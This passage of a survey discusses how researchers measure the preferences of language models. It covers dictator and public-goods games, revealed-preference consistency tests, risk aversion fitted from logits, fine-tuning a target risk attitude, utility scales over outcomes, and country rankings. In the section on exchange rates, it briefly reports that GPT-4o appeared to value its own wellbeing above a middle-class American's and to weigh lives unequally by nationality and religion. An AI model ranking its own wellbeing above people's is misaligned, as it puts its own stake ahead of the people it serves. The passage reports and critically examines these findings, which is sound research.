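The researchers fitted one utility function to both kinds of data. It has weights for money, the gap between the players' earnings, and the environment, and another parameter sets how much of the weight on money goes to the partner's share. For the games, they also estimated how far ahead the model planned, how much it discounted the future, how consistently it chose the better option, and how often it repeated its last move or answered at random. Without these estimates, a model that failed to plan ahead could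 look selfish.

With no persona in the prompt, all three models valued the partner's money about as much as their own in the one-off choices, but gave it almost no weight in every game. The environment also mattered less in the games. Poor planning cannot fully explain this difference, which remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves in that round than their one-off choices had predicted.

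Abels and colleagues found almost no aversion to inequality in either setting, which seems to conflict with the Federal Reserve results. They used newer models, which may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differ. Every division of a fixed pot has the same total, so a dictator who cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer one division over another. In several of the fifteen instruments, a gift is worth more or less to the recipient than it costs the giver. Such choices can distinguish a preference for equal shares from one for large totals, and these models seemed to favor large totals.

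The gap between the two settings may exist because one-off questions about sharing are easy to recognise as tests of generosity, while a long prompt about contribution rates and thresholds may look more like a problem to solve. Cook and colleagues mention an experiment in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggested that someone was judging its answers. Abels and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they used only one wording for each game.

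They also relate their work to earlier experiments that found systematic differences between models in trust, bargaining and cooperation, including those in a 2026 working paper by Douglas Araujo and Harald Uhlig on how language models divide money in the ultimatum game. If models differ this much, a result for one is weak evidence about language models in general.

### Does the preference belong to the model or to the character?

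Phelps and Russell are too quick to infer that no behaviour is intrinsic to a model because its behaviour depends so heavily on the prompt. A disposition to share is a pattern in what someone gives across situations. Nobody can observe a person's generosity outside all circumstances either, and human dictators give different amounts depending on their mood and on how anonymous they are. We also can't tell what GPT-3.5 does when nobody asks it to play a miser from its ability to play one, just as we can't tell how much an actor gives to charity from his performance as Scrooge.

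The comparison with an actor is limited because an actor has a life offstage, whereas a model always responds to some prompt, even a blank one. But post-training makes a chat model respond in a particular manner even when nobody has described a character, so the assistant character cannot come only from hidden opening text. In this limited sense, the model has a default. Phelps and Russell also suggest that GPT models may return cooperation for cooperation by default, because their control group played the prisoner's dilemma much like their cooperative group.

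Changing the character a model plays can help show whether a default belongs only to the assistant. Equal splits mostly persisted with the 60 fictional Americans, whose descriptions left open how they felt about sharing, but not when GPT-3.5 was given a character with a selfish motive. Abels and colleagues likewise found that characters told to care only about their own money had an average altruism weight of 0.05 in the games, while those told to care only about their partner's had one of 0.93. In these cases, the model plays whatever motive the prompt supplies and shares fairly evenly if the prompt supplies none. An interpretationist can accept that pattern as a preference, though it suggests a willingness to follow the prompt more than a commitment to equality.

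The model still split the money equally when asked to think like fictional Americans, but this result is less impressive than it looks. The example prompt that Cook and colleagues print first tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, then asks it to think like Kayla, a secretary. The model may therefore have been answering as an assistant imagining a secretary's choice.

There is also some evidence that the model itself influences how its characters behave, beyond what the prompt specifies. Abels and colleagues predicted a character's new choices better when they estimated its preferences from its behaviour than when they set them to the values the instructions intended. For preferences about inequality, estimates from two different games were usually closer to each other than to the intended values. Characters also departed from their instructions in the same ways across games. Estimates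 from one game helped to predict choices in another, often better than assuming that the character pursued its instructed goals perfectly. So the prompt does not completely determine how a character behaves, but nobody has shown that a model influences every character it plays in the same way.

Personas seem to affect what a model chooses much more than how consistently it chooses. Wang and colleagues gave models 25 budgets to divide at varying prices and scored how consistent their choices were under Samuelson's axiom, with 1 meaning no contradictions. GPT-4o scored between 0.99 and 1. Assigning a gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation had no significant effect on this score in any of the four models. In a separate set of games, which included the dictator and ultimatum games, the same kinds of persona significantly changed 100 of 280 average decisions, and occupations had the most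 influence.

A model's answers could still be too sensitive to prompts for us to say it has preferences. A reasonable standard is that changes relevant to the choice, such as who receives the money, should affect the answers far more than irrelevant ones, such as capital letters. Phelps and Russell's statistical models allow this comparison. In the dictator game with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, replacing a competitive character with an altruistic one multiplied the odds of a larger gift by about 350. Typical variation among prompts of the same kind, which differed in details such as wording, letter case and labels, multiplied the odds by about 4.

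In the prisoner's dilemma, against the tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting, the corresponding figures were 3.5 and 2.7. Character clearly mattered more than presentation in the first game, but the two mattered nearly equally in the prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter who had used only one wording there could easily have mistaken the effect of a label for a difference in motive.

Changes that do matter should also move choices in a direction that someone could predict. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari in which GPT-4 nearly always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma between friends and nearly always defected in three business and workplace settings. The shift was extreme but easy to understand, and many people would expect it of one another. The opposite changes in patience that Cook and colleagues found in the job-search task don't meet this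 requirement.

The effect of the answer format is more troubling, because the format should not matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of amount with a list of 21 options, 11 of the 20 average decisions they measured in the games changed significantly. The two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also divided budgets less consistently when they had to choose from the list or were given all 25 budgets in one prompt. The single prompt lowered Qwen's consistency score for risky choices from 0.98 to 0.74. GPT-4o and the large DeepSeek model stayed about as consistent as before under both changes.

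Wang and colleagues therefore recommend letting the model answer freely, asking successive questions in separate prompts, and assigning a persona only when studying the persona itself. They also recommend reporting how often a model fails to give a valid answer. The studies of dividing money depart from this advice in different ways, so their levels of giving are hard to compare. Phelps and Russell told GPT-3.5's control participants to earn money for themselves and gave them a choice of five amounts to give away. These participants gave away 18 per cent on average. Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker asked GPT-3.5 to play an undergraduate student and found it fairer than human players.

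## Choosing portfolios: risk preferences read from a model's output scores

Almost any single choice is consistent with some preference, so economists learn more from many related choices, where they can check whether one ranking of the options could have produced them all. Researchers have run this check on language models, and two have also treated the scores inside a model as its utilities.

### Do the choices fit one ranking?

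Samuelson's axiom rules out a direct conflict between two purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, also rules out conflicts that run through several. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, we infer that the shopper ranks x at least as high as y. If the shopper also buys y when bundle z would have cost no more, we infer that x ranks at least as high as z, and longer chains work the same way. GARP requires that the shopper then never buys z when x costs less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when a shopper maximising some continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good could have made them. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that a consumer who satisfies GARP need not be consciously maximising anything.

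*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example of a violation, which is easiest to follow with a budget of 100 points. At first, good A costs half a point per unit and good B costs one point, and the shopper buys 40 units of A and 80 of B. Then the prices swap, and the shopper buys 100 units of A and none of B. The second bundle would have cost only 50 points at the first prices, so the first purchase implies that the shopper prefers the first bundle. But the first bundle would have cost only 80 points at the second prices, so the second purchase implies the opposite preference.

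The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such conflicts are. The researcher counts a bundle as rejected only if it cost less than a fraction e of the budget, and lowers e from 1 until the conflicts disappear. In the example, the conflict disappears at 0.8, because the second purchase no longer counts as rejecting the first bundle. A shopper without conflicts scores 1.

Many economists describe a score of 0.8 as wasting 20 per cent of one's money. Echenique objects that a shopper whose choices fit no utility function has no fixed goal that they could have reached with less money. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) gives a more careful reading, in which a score of 0.8 means that there is some utility function for which the shopper could never have done better with less than 80 per cent of the money. The score is also a poor measure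 of how often a chooser is inconsistent. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice follows one set of tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches between two sets every period, and both score 0.8.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. The test had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. In each version, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs had no violation, and the average score was between 0.997 and 0.999. People who took the same test averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

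GPT-3.5 was clearly not choosing at random, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But the test rules out little else. With two goods, any inconsistent set of choices includes two choices that directly conflict, so checking longer chains adds nothing. A program could also pass perfectly by always spending 50 points on each good, always buying equal amounts of both, or always putting everything into the cheaper one, without any information about what the goods were.

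GPT-3.5's answers look like the product of such a rule. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters, the weight on one good and a measure of how readily the chooser replaces one good with the other. The weight was between 0.50 and 0.52 in all four versions, and the other parameter was between 0.46 and 0.52. In people, the second parameter ranged from 0.33 for money shared with a stranger to 0.98 for money now or later. It is unlikely that the model's patience, generosity and taste in food would all happen to have nearly the same two parameters.

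A simpler explanation, which Chen and colleagues did not test, is that the model divided the points in proportion to how many units each point buys. This is the best plan when both parameters equal one half. If a point buys three units of A or one of B, 75 points go to A and 25 to B. The prompt stated prices as the number of units that one point buys. A program that did this calculation would score 1 and yield nearly the same fitted "preferences" for meat as for money.

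Changing the format lowered the model's average scores substantially. They fell to between 0.698 and 0.901 when Chen and colleagues stated the same prices as the number of points that one unit costs, and to between 0.780 and 0.908 when the model had to pick from eleven ready-made bundles. People's scores also fell, but by less.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses a harder test, with 50 budgets of three goods each. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests that richer tests would suit language models, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. But Andrews also points out that a perfect score does not identify the preference, because many utility functions fit the same finite set of choices. To learn what a model prefers, a researcher has to assume a form for the utility function and estimate its parameters.

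### Treating the scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for choices between investments. They tested seven models whose weights anyone can download and five proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each question, the model must choose between two portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns may vary. The question ends with "I choose Option", so the next token should be A or B. Buchanan and Foster call the answers revealed preferences, but the choices are hypothetical.

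For the downloadable models, Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the two letters directly. This is an advantage over experiments with people, because a single run gives the exact probability of each answer. Logits are mostly unavailable for the proprietary models, so they asked those models each estimation question 20 times and estimated the probabilities from the answers.

Their argument for treating logits as utilities starts from a mathematical identity. Softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, gives token i the probability

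P(i) = e^(u_i/T) / Σ_j e^(u_j/T),

where u_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Now imagine a chooser who adds a separate random shock, T times ε, to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the chooser picks option i with exactly the probability above. To see why, fix the shock ε that option i receives and write t for e^(−ε). Option j then falls short of i with probability exp(−t · e^((u_j − u_i)/T)). Multiplying over all the other options and averaging over the possible shocks gives the integral of e^(−Kt) over all positive t, where K is the sum of e^((u_j − u_i)/T) over every option, including i. The integral is 1/K, which is the softmax formula.

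The economist Daniel McFadden used this random utility model in the 1970s to study human choices. Economists have to infer people's utilities, but Buchanan and Foster can directly read the language model's logits, which take the place of utilities.

The identity holds for any logits, even those of a network with random weights, so it provides no evidence that a model has preferences. Buchanan and Foster accept that the network's design does not guarantee stable preferences, and they test for stability separately.

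The gap between the two logits is inside the model and causes the choice, but this does not settle the matter in favour of the inner-state reading either. The model computes a new gap for every prompt, and the gap concerns the letters A and B, whichever portfolios they stand for. It is closer to the act of choosing than to the preference behind the choice. A preference would have to shape the gap in a similar way across many different questions.

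### Two numbers for a risk attitude

To describe how the gap depends on the portfolios, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, has the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

A portfolio's utility, V, is the average value of x − βx² over its possible returns x. If β is zero, only the expected return matters. A positive β penalises risk, and a larger β penalises it more. They then assume that the logit gap between portfolios A and B is κ(V_A − V_B), where κ measures how strongly the model's scores respond to a difference in utility.

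The sample question offers a choice between a portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The term in brackets is 100 + 25 = 125 for the first and 400 + 144 = 544 for the second. The second portfolio's return is 7 points higher, and its penalty is larger by 419β. For Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the estimates are κ = 0.311 and β = 0.0031. The utility difference is about 5.7 and the logit gap about 1.8, so the model should choose the riskier portfolio about 85 per cent of the time. For Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral, κ is 0.098 and β is 0.0114. The utility difference is then only 2.2 and the logit gap 0.22, so this model should choose the riskier portfolio about 55 per cent of the time.

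Ministral's answer is close to 50–50 because it penalises risk more than Qwen does and its scores respond less to differences in utility. With Qwen's β and Ministral's own κ, it would choose the riskier portfolio about 64 per cent of the time. Both models still lean towards the riskier portfolio at this level of risk. If that portfolio's standard deviation were 35 per cent instead of 20, the formula predicts that Qwen would choose it 73 per cent of the time and Ministral only 33 per cent.

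### Position bias

A language model may favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. Buchanan and Foster measured this position bias by offering two identical portfolios, which should each receive half the probability. Their index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal treatment, and only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 scored above 0.3. Qwen3-14B scored 0.001, which means the letter for one portfolio was typically about two thousand times as likely as the letter for the other.

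To remove the bias, they asked every question twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. Suppose a model scores A 2.0 higher than B when portfolio X is option A, and 0.8 higher when X is option B. In both cases the model will probably answer A. Half the difference between the two gaps is 0.6, which is the part due to X itself, and half their sum is 1.4, which is the part due to A being listed first. The correction works even if the position effect varies from one question to another, as long as it is the same in both orders. The corrected scores in effect describe a hypothetical model with the same preferences but no position bias. Anyone who uses the real model will still get answers that depend on the order.

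Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position bias can affect models' choices even when the portfolios differ, although their main text says it does so only when the portfolios are identical and the choice makes no difference. When one portfolio had both higher return and lower risk, the seven open models always chose it, whichever position it was in. When higher return came with higher risk, they picked the same position in both orders in 14 per cent of pairs, so position alone decided those answers. For portfolios designed to be almost equally attractive, the share was 42 per cent. Dividing the average bonus by κ converts it into expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points.

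### How orderly are the choices?

After this correction, every model always ranked a portfolio above one with a lower return and more risk. Every model also passed a continuity test, which checks whether a portfolio that improves in small steps reaches a point where the model is indifferent between it and a fixed alternative. The continuity test is easy to pass because it uses only sequences that start worse than the alternative and end better.

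Transitivity is more demanding. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. The models did so in 86 to 100 per cent of cases, with Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest. Choosing at random would succeed half the time. Consistency may be easier when each option is just two numbers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models judged moral vignettes, and a single ranking of principles fitted only 36 of 60 sets of choices. Whether a ranking fitted depended on the severity of the cases and the order of presentation.

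The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding a third option should not change the relative odds of the first two. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the others. The index, which is 1 if the odds stay the same, ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 (equivalent to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15) to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B (a factor of about 1.2). People violate the requirement too, because a poor option can make a similar but better one look more attractive.

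However, the index also partly reflects κ. When a model's κ is small, its output scores hardly respond to anything, including a third option. Gemma 4 has the largest κ of the twelve models and Llama 3.1 8B the smallest. Buchanan and Foster found the same effect when they trained three versions of one model with the same target for β and different targets for κ. Raising κ from 1 to 4 lowered the index from 0.95 to 0.50. Gemma 4's low index therefore does not show that its underlying ranking is less stable than Llama's.

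All twelve estimates of β were positive, so every model was risk-averse. The largest estimate was nearly four times the smallest. The results for the seven open models are below. R² is the share of the variation in the corrected logit gaps that the formula accounts for.

| Model | κ | β, original wording | β, compact list | β, neutral sentences | R², selected questions | R², random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
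| Qwen3-8B | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

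### Is the fitted risk attitude a real pattern?

For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them one by one. The formula uses two numbers, β and κ, to summarise 680 logit gaps. If its errors are normally distributed, it saves about ½ · log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits per gap compared with listing the gaps to the same precision. For the open models, this is 1.6 to 2.7 bits per gap, or more than a thousand bits in all. Stating β and κ takes perhaps a few dozen bits, so the pattern is real by Dennett's standard.

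The fit depends on the choice of questions. Buchanan and Foster had selected pairs with large and varied differences in return and risk, because these give the most precise estimates. When they drew the pairs at random, R² fell to between 0.48 and 0.71, and the saving to between 0.5 and 0.9 bits per question. The estimates of κ rose for every model, by up to 47 per cent. This suggests that the scores level off when one portfolio is far better, whereas the formula assumes that they keep growing in proportion. The estimates of β changed by no more than about 12 per cent. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to the strength of a model's preference, but a fairly reliable guide to how the model trades return against risk in questions with this wording.

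Changing the wording had much larger effects. One alternative prompt listed the same figures more compactly, and the other used neutral sentences with "select" instead of "choose". With the compact list, Ministral, the most cautious of the seven models, became about as cautious as Gemma 4, as its β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most cautious to almost indifferent to risk. For these two models, the differences between wordings were as large as the differences that Buchanan and Foster emphasise between companies' models.

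The two models also have the smallest κ. Because β is the response to risk divided by the response to return, it is unstable when the response to return is weak. Gemma 4 responds strongly to return, and its β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings and in the random questions. An interpretationist has good reason to say that Gemma 4 is averse to risk in choices of this kind. For Llama 3.1 8B, the artefact reading fits better, since a change that no investor would care about nearly removes the measured attitude to risk.

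Even for Gemma 4, the evidence comes from one kind of question, phrased in the language of finance textbooks. These books teach that investors should demand a higher return for more risk, so a model that had learned to give the textbook answer would also get a positive β. What it had learned might not carry over to a choice between jobs or medical treatments. Buchanan and Foster say their measure need not apply outside the class of choices they tested, and note that people's attitudes to risk also vary across areas of life.

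### Training a model to a chosen attitude

Someone who lets a model invest for them might want it to share their attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster therefore tried to train such an attitude into Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a model's weights. They chose a target β, calculated the logit gap that the formula implies for each pair of portfolios, and trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its own gap and the implied gap. The training also penalised position bias, answers other than A or B, and changes in the odds when a third portfolio appeared.

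The trained model's estimated β was 0.000087 when the target was 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, and 0.00456 when the target was 0.0045. Both targets are more than three standard errors from the estimates, going by the standard errors that Buchanan and Foster report, although they say that both lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. The differences are still tiny in practical terms. On questions that the models had not seen in training, R² was above 0.99, and the models now gave identical portfolios almost equal probabilities.

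This confirms that the method can recover a risk attitude when a model has one of the assumed form, but it doesn't show that models without this training have one. The success is also less surprising because the training directly targeted the quantity that the researchers then measured. They tested the trained models on new portfolios but with the same kind of question, so we don't know whether the new attitude would affect a different decision, such as one about insurance. Later experiments that train preferences into models look for effects on different tasks.

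A formula can fit the corrected scores almost perfectly while the model's actual answers remain sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. This happened with an earlier version of the training, which lacked most of the penalties for irrelevant influences. With the target of 0.0001, the R² was 0.9997, but the index for independence of irrelevant alternatives was only 0.36, and the model still treated identical portfolios unequally.

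### Models that reason before they answer

Buchanan and Foster describe their results as the default preference a model has before it reasons. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so this default may have little influence on their final choice.

Buchanan and Foster also asked four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimate of β fell by more than 40 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B. Position bias generally got worse. Llama now favoured the portfolio listed first as much as if its expected return were about 14 percentage points higher. However, asking a model to explain its reasoning differs from training it to work through problems, and only Qwen3-8B of these four models had been trained to do that.

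Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the two kinds of model directly. They gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, changed the order of the options, and described the outcomes sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses. These changes barely affected the leading reasoning models, whose choices closely matched those of someone who always takes the option with the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For the leading conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5, and order and wording strongly affected their choices. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

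When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard model of risky choice, the two groups had similar attitudes to risk. They differed mainly in how sharply they responded to differences in value, which Buchanan and Foster represent with κ. The estimates of risk attitude need caution because they can change greatly with the details of the model. One parameter is 1 for a chooser who is neutral towards risk and close to 0 for one who is extremely averse to it. For the human participants, it was 0.87 in one version of the model and 0.04 in another that treated noise and losses differently, although both fitted the data about equally well.

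A reasoning model may come close to the highest average payoff simply because it treats the question as an arithmetic problem. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered a small Qwen3 model a choice between a guaranteed amount and a gamble. With reasoning turned on, the model switched from one to the other almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff equalled the guaranteed amount. If this is a preference, it is a preference for the mathematically correct answer. The same model refused nearly every gamble when it was told to play a frightened character.

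Arithmetic is less useful for choosing between gambles when the prompt doesn't state the odds. Tak and colleagues also had the model choose between a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and one with an unknown chance, in a prompt worded to favour neither. The model strongly preferred the known chance, as people often do. Portfolio questions are similar, because no calculation can determine how much return is worth giving up for less risk. Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models ignore order and wording in simple gambles may therefore not apply to portfolio questions.

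## Ranking outcomes in the world: fitted utilities and changes of context

Portfolio questions measure how a model trades return against risk in one kind of decision. A more ambitious aim is to put everything a model might care about on a single scale, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted such a scale to the answers of 23 language models and concluded that large models develop value systems nobody designed. Other researchers have since asked similar questions in different settings, and some of the measurements have held up much better than others.

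### One scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each question, they presented two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They call these answers stated preferences. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel position bias, and usually asked each question ten times. They used the share of answers in favour of an outcome to estimate the probability that the model chooses it.

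There are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about all of them. The researchers began with a random selection, fitted utilities to the answers, and then asked mainly about pairs with similar utilities that they had not asked about often.

To fit the utilities, they used a random utility model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a fresh draw, at every comparison, from a bell curve with mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x. The chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher draw, which gives

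P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. Unlike the logistic model, this one gives every outcome its own amount of noise. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 92 per cent of the time. If both are 1, it does so 76 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices in held-out pairs more accurately for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Those models also made fewer circular choices. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of triples were circular, compared with the quarter that coin tosses would produce. Newer models are similarly consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted the same kind of utility model to seven newer language models and predicted 94.4 per cent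 of held-out choices. However, promising the models outcomes they preferred did not improve their work.

Mazeika and colleagues also used lotteries to check whether the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. For instance, they tested whether the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing falls halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. The utilities of more capable models followed this rule more closely. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so the ranking extends beyond one-letter answers.

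The models' internal computations also provide some evidence. The researchers gave a model a single outcome and trained a simple formula to predict the outcome's utility from the numbers the network computed for it. In large models, this worked almost as well as fitting the utilities directly, so information about an outcome's rank is present before the model is given any alternative. But a model that only represented how people rank outcomes would contain such information too, and predicting a choice from this information does not show that the choice depends on it.

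Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is more than "parroting", because a haphazard collection of biases would not produce a consistent ranking. That is a good argument against haphazard biases, but what people write isn't haphazard. Most writers agree, for example, that death is worse than debt. A model that accurately reproduced their views would have a consistent ranking, and a better model would reproduce them more accurately. The researchers also found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models improve, and suggest that this is because their training text overlaps. If so, coherence that rises with scale is roughly what we would expect from good imitation.

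### The price of a life

The most widely quoted results are exchange rates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seemed willing to give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these rates from the model's many choices between different numbers of lives, and never asked it to state them.

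For each country X, they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving N lives there:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X.

The number b_X is the utility of saving one life, since ln(1) is zero, and a_X measures how much the utility rises with the number saved. Because of the logarithm, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. The researchers left out any case where the curve fitted badly.

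Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.4 for both countries, and that saving one life has a utility of 1.0 in country X and 0.1 in country Y. The number of lives in Y that equals one life in X solves

0.4 · ln(N) + 0.1 = 1.0.

So ln(N) is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and N is about 9.5. The general formula, starting from one life in X, is N = e^((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y). Because the formula involves a division and then an exponential, small changes in the utilities can produce very large changes in N. The table shows what happens if we change one number at a time, with a variance of 0.5 for each outcome.

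| Invented case | Chance of choosing one life in X over one in Y | Lives in Y equal to one in X |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 82% | 9.5 |
| One life in Y has utility 0.3 | 76% | 5.8 |
| One life in Y has utility −0.1 | 86% | 15.6 |
| Utility rises half as fast with numbers (a = 0.2) | 82% | 90 |

Country X ranks above country Y in every row, and the choice between single lives barely changes, yet the exchange rate varies from about 6 to 90. The last row is the most troubling because when choices depend little on the number of people saved, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a very large rate. A rate of ten to one could therefore mean that the model gives much less weight to American lives, or that it gives them slightly less weight and its choices depend little on how many people are saved. Some of Buchanan and Foster's estimates of risk aversion were unstable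 for the same reason.

If the two countries have different slopes, the rate depends on the number of lives. With a slope of 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y, one life in X still equals 9.5 in Y, but ten lives in X equal 169 in Y, or about 17 each.

### Other languages, labels and wordings

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions altered the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions from English into six other languages, introduced typing errors and odd capitalization, rephrased the request, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. They also put the questions after long stretches of computer code. In each case, the utilities correlated strongly with the originals.

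They also had to deal with position bias. GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was option A. But it consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. The researchers conclude that always answering A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. In support, they found that treating such answers as a 50–50 split improved predictions for held-out pairs.

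That is a reasonable interpretation of the car example, which also shows that a ranking is much easier to establish than a price. The answers put the car's value firmly between $1,000 and $10,000, but we can't narrow that tenfold range unless we trust the one comparison where position decided the answer.

### Countries in the silicon gaze

Countries are a good test of how far such rankings depend on the setting, because researchers had already reported a strong and apparently stable bias in how they are ranked. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) sent GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions in the spring of 2025. The questions compared 197 countries, and various states, cities and neighbourhoods, on up to 311 topics, such as which country is safer, has better bread or has smarter people. ChatGPT normally answers such questions with a list of considerations, so the instructions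 included "You have to pick one."

A country gained a point if the model chose it in both orders and lost one if the model chose the other country both times. The resulting rankings tended to favour rich and Western places. For example, nearly all of Africa ranked in the middle or lower for smartness, and France came first for bread. But Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes". Kerche and colleagues think the bias is intrinsic to generative AI and comes partly from what the training text covers.

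The model gave the same answer to a repeated question 97 per cent of the time, but its choices failed the researchers' test of transitivity. Adding up wins and losses produces a ranking even when choices are intransitive, so the maps that Kerche and colleagues published could look orderly even where the model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. About 16 per cent of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, most often when the question was insulting.

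Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, then tested whether rankings like these hold when the model is also doing another task. They used two Llama models, Qwen3, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between two options in five contexts. In four of them, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to make the choice as part of the task. The fifth context was neutral and contained only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing, and the main patterns also appeared when they had to answer immediately. The models made more than 1.2 million choices across the study's two experiments.

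In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, and two, democracy and life expectancy, were more factual. Five models, six traits and ten pairs of the five contexts gave 300 comparisons. The models' choices of country differed significantly between contexts in 37 per cent of these comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The share was 40 per cent for matters of taste and 31 per cent for the more factual traits.

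To test whether any change of wording would have the same effect as a change of context, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased instructions. Only 3 of 30 comparisons between the old and new wordings differed significantly, against 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts. Changing the temperature had a similarly small effect. The earlier robustness checks introduced typing errors and unrelated code, which do not change the purpose of the answer in the way that asking for a news article does. Those checks could therefore succeed without showing whether the rankings hold across contexts.

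Compared with their own averages, all five models' rankings shifted towards the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North in the neutral context. On matters of taste, the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries changed by about 1.9 places between the contexts in which a model most favoured each group, which is noticeable in a list of 15. For factual traits, the gap changed by only 0.4 places, so the significant differences mostly reflect reshuffling within each group. An audit that uses only the bare question is therefore likely to find more northern bias than one that asks a model to write something.

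The direction of the bias doesn't follow the developer's country either, although Kerche and colleagues had suggested that models from other countries, such as China's DeepSeek, would have different biases from ChatGPT. On matters of taste, the French Mistral, the Chinese Qwen and the American Claude all leaned towards the Global South, while the American GPT-4o mini had favoured the North in the earlier study. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that DeepSeek, like ChatGPT and Gemini, put the United States first most often when recommending travel destinations. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that favouritism between countries such as the United States and China varied with the model and the pair of countries, and that instructions to avoid bias often increased the number of "equal" answers.

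### Utilities in five contexts

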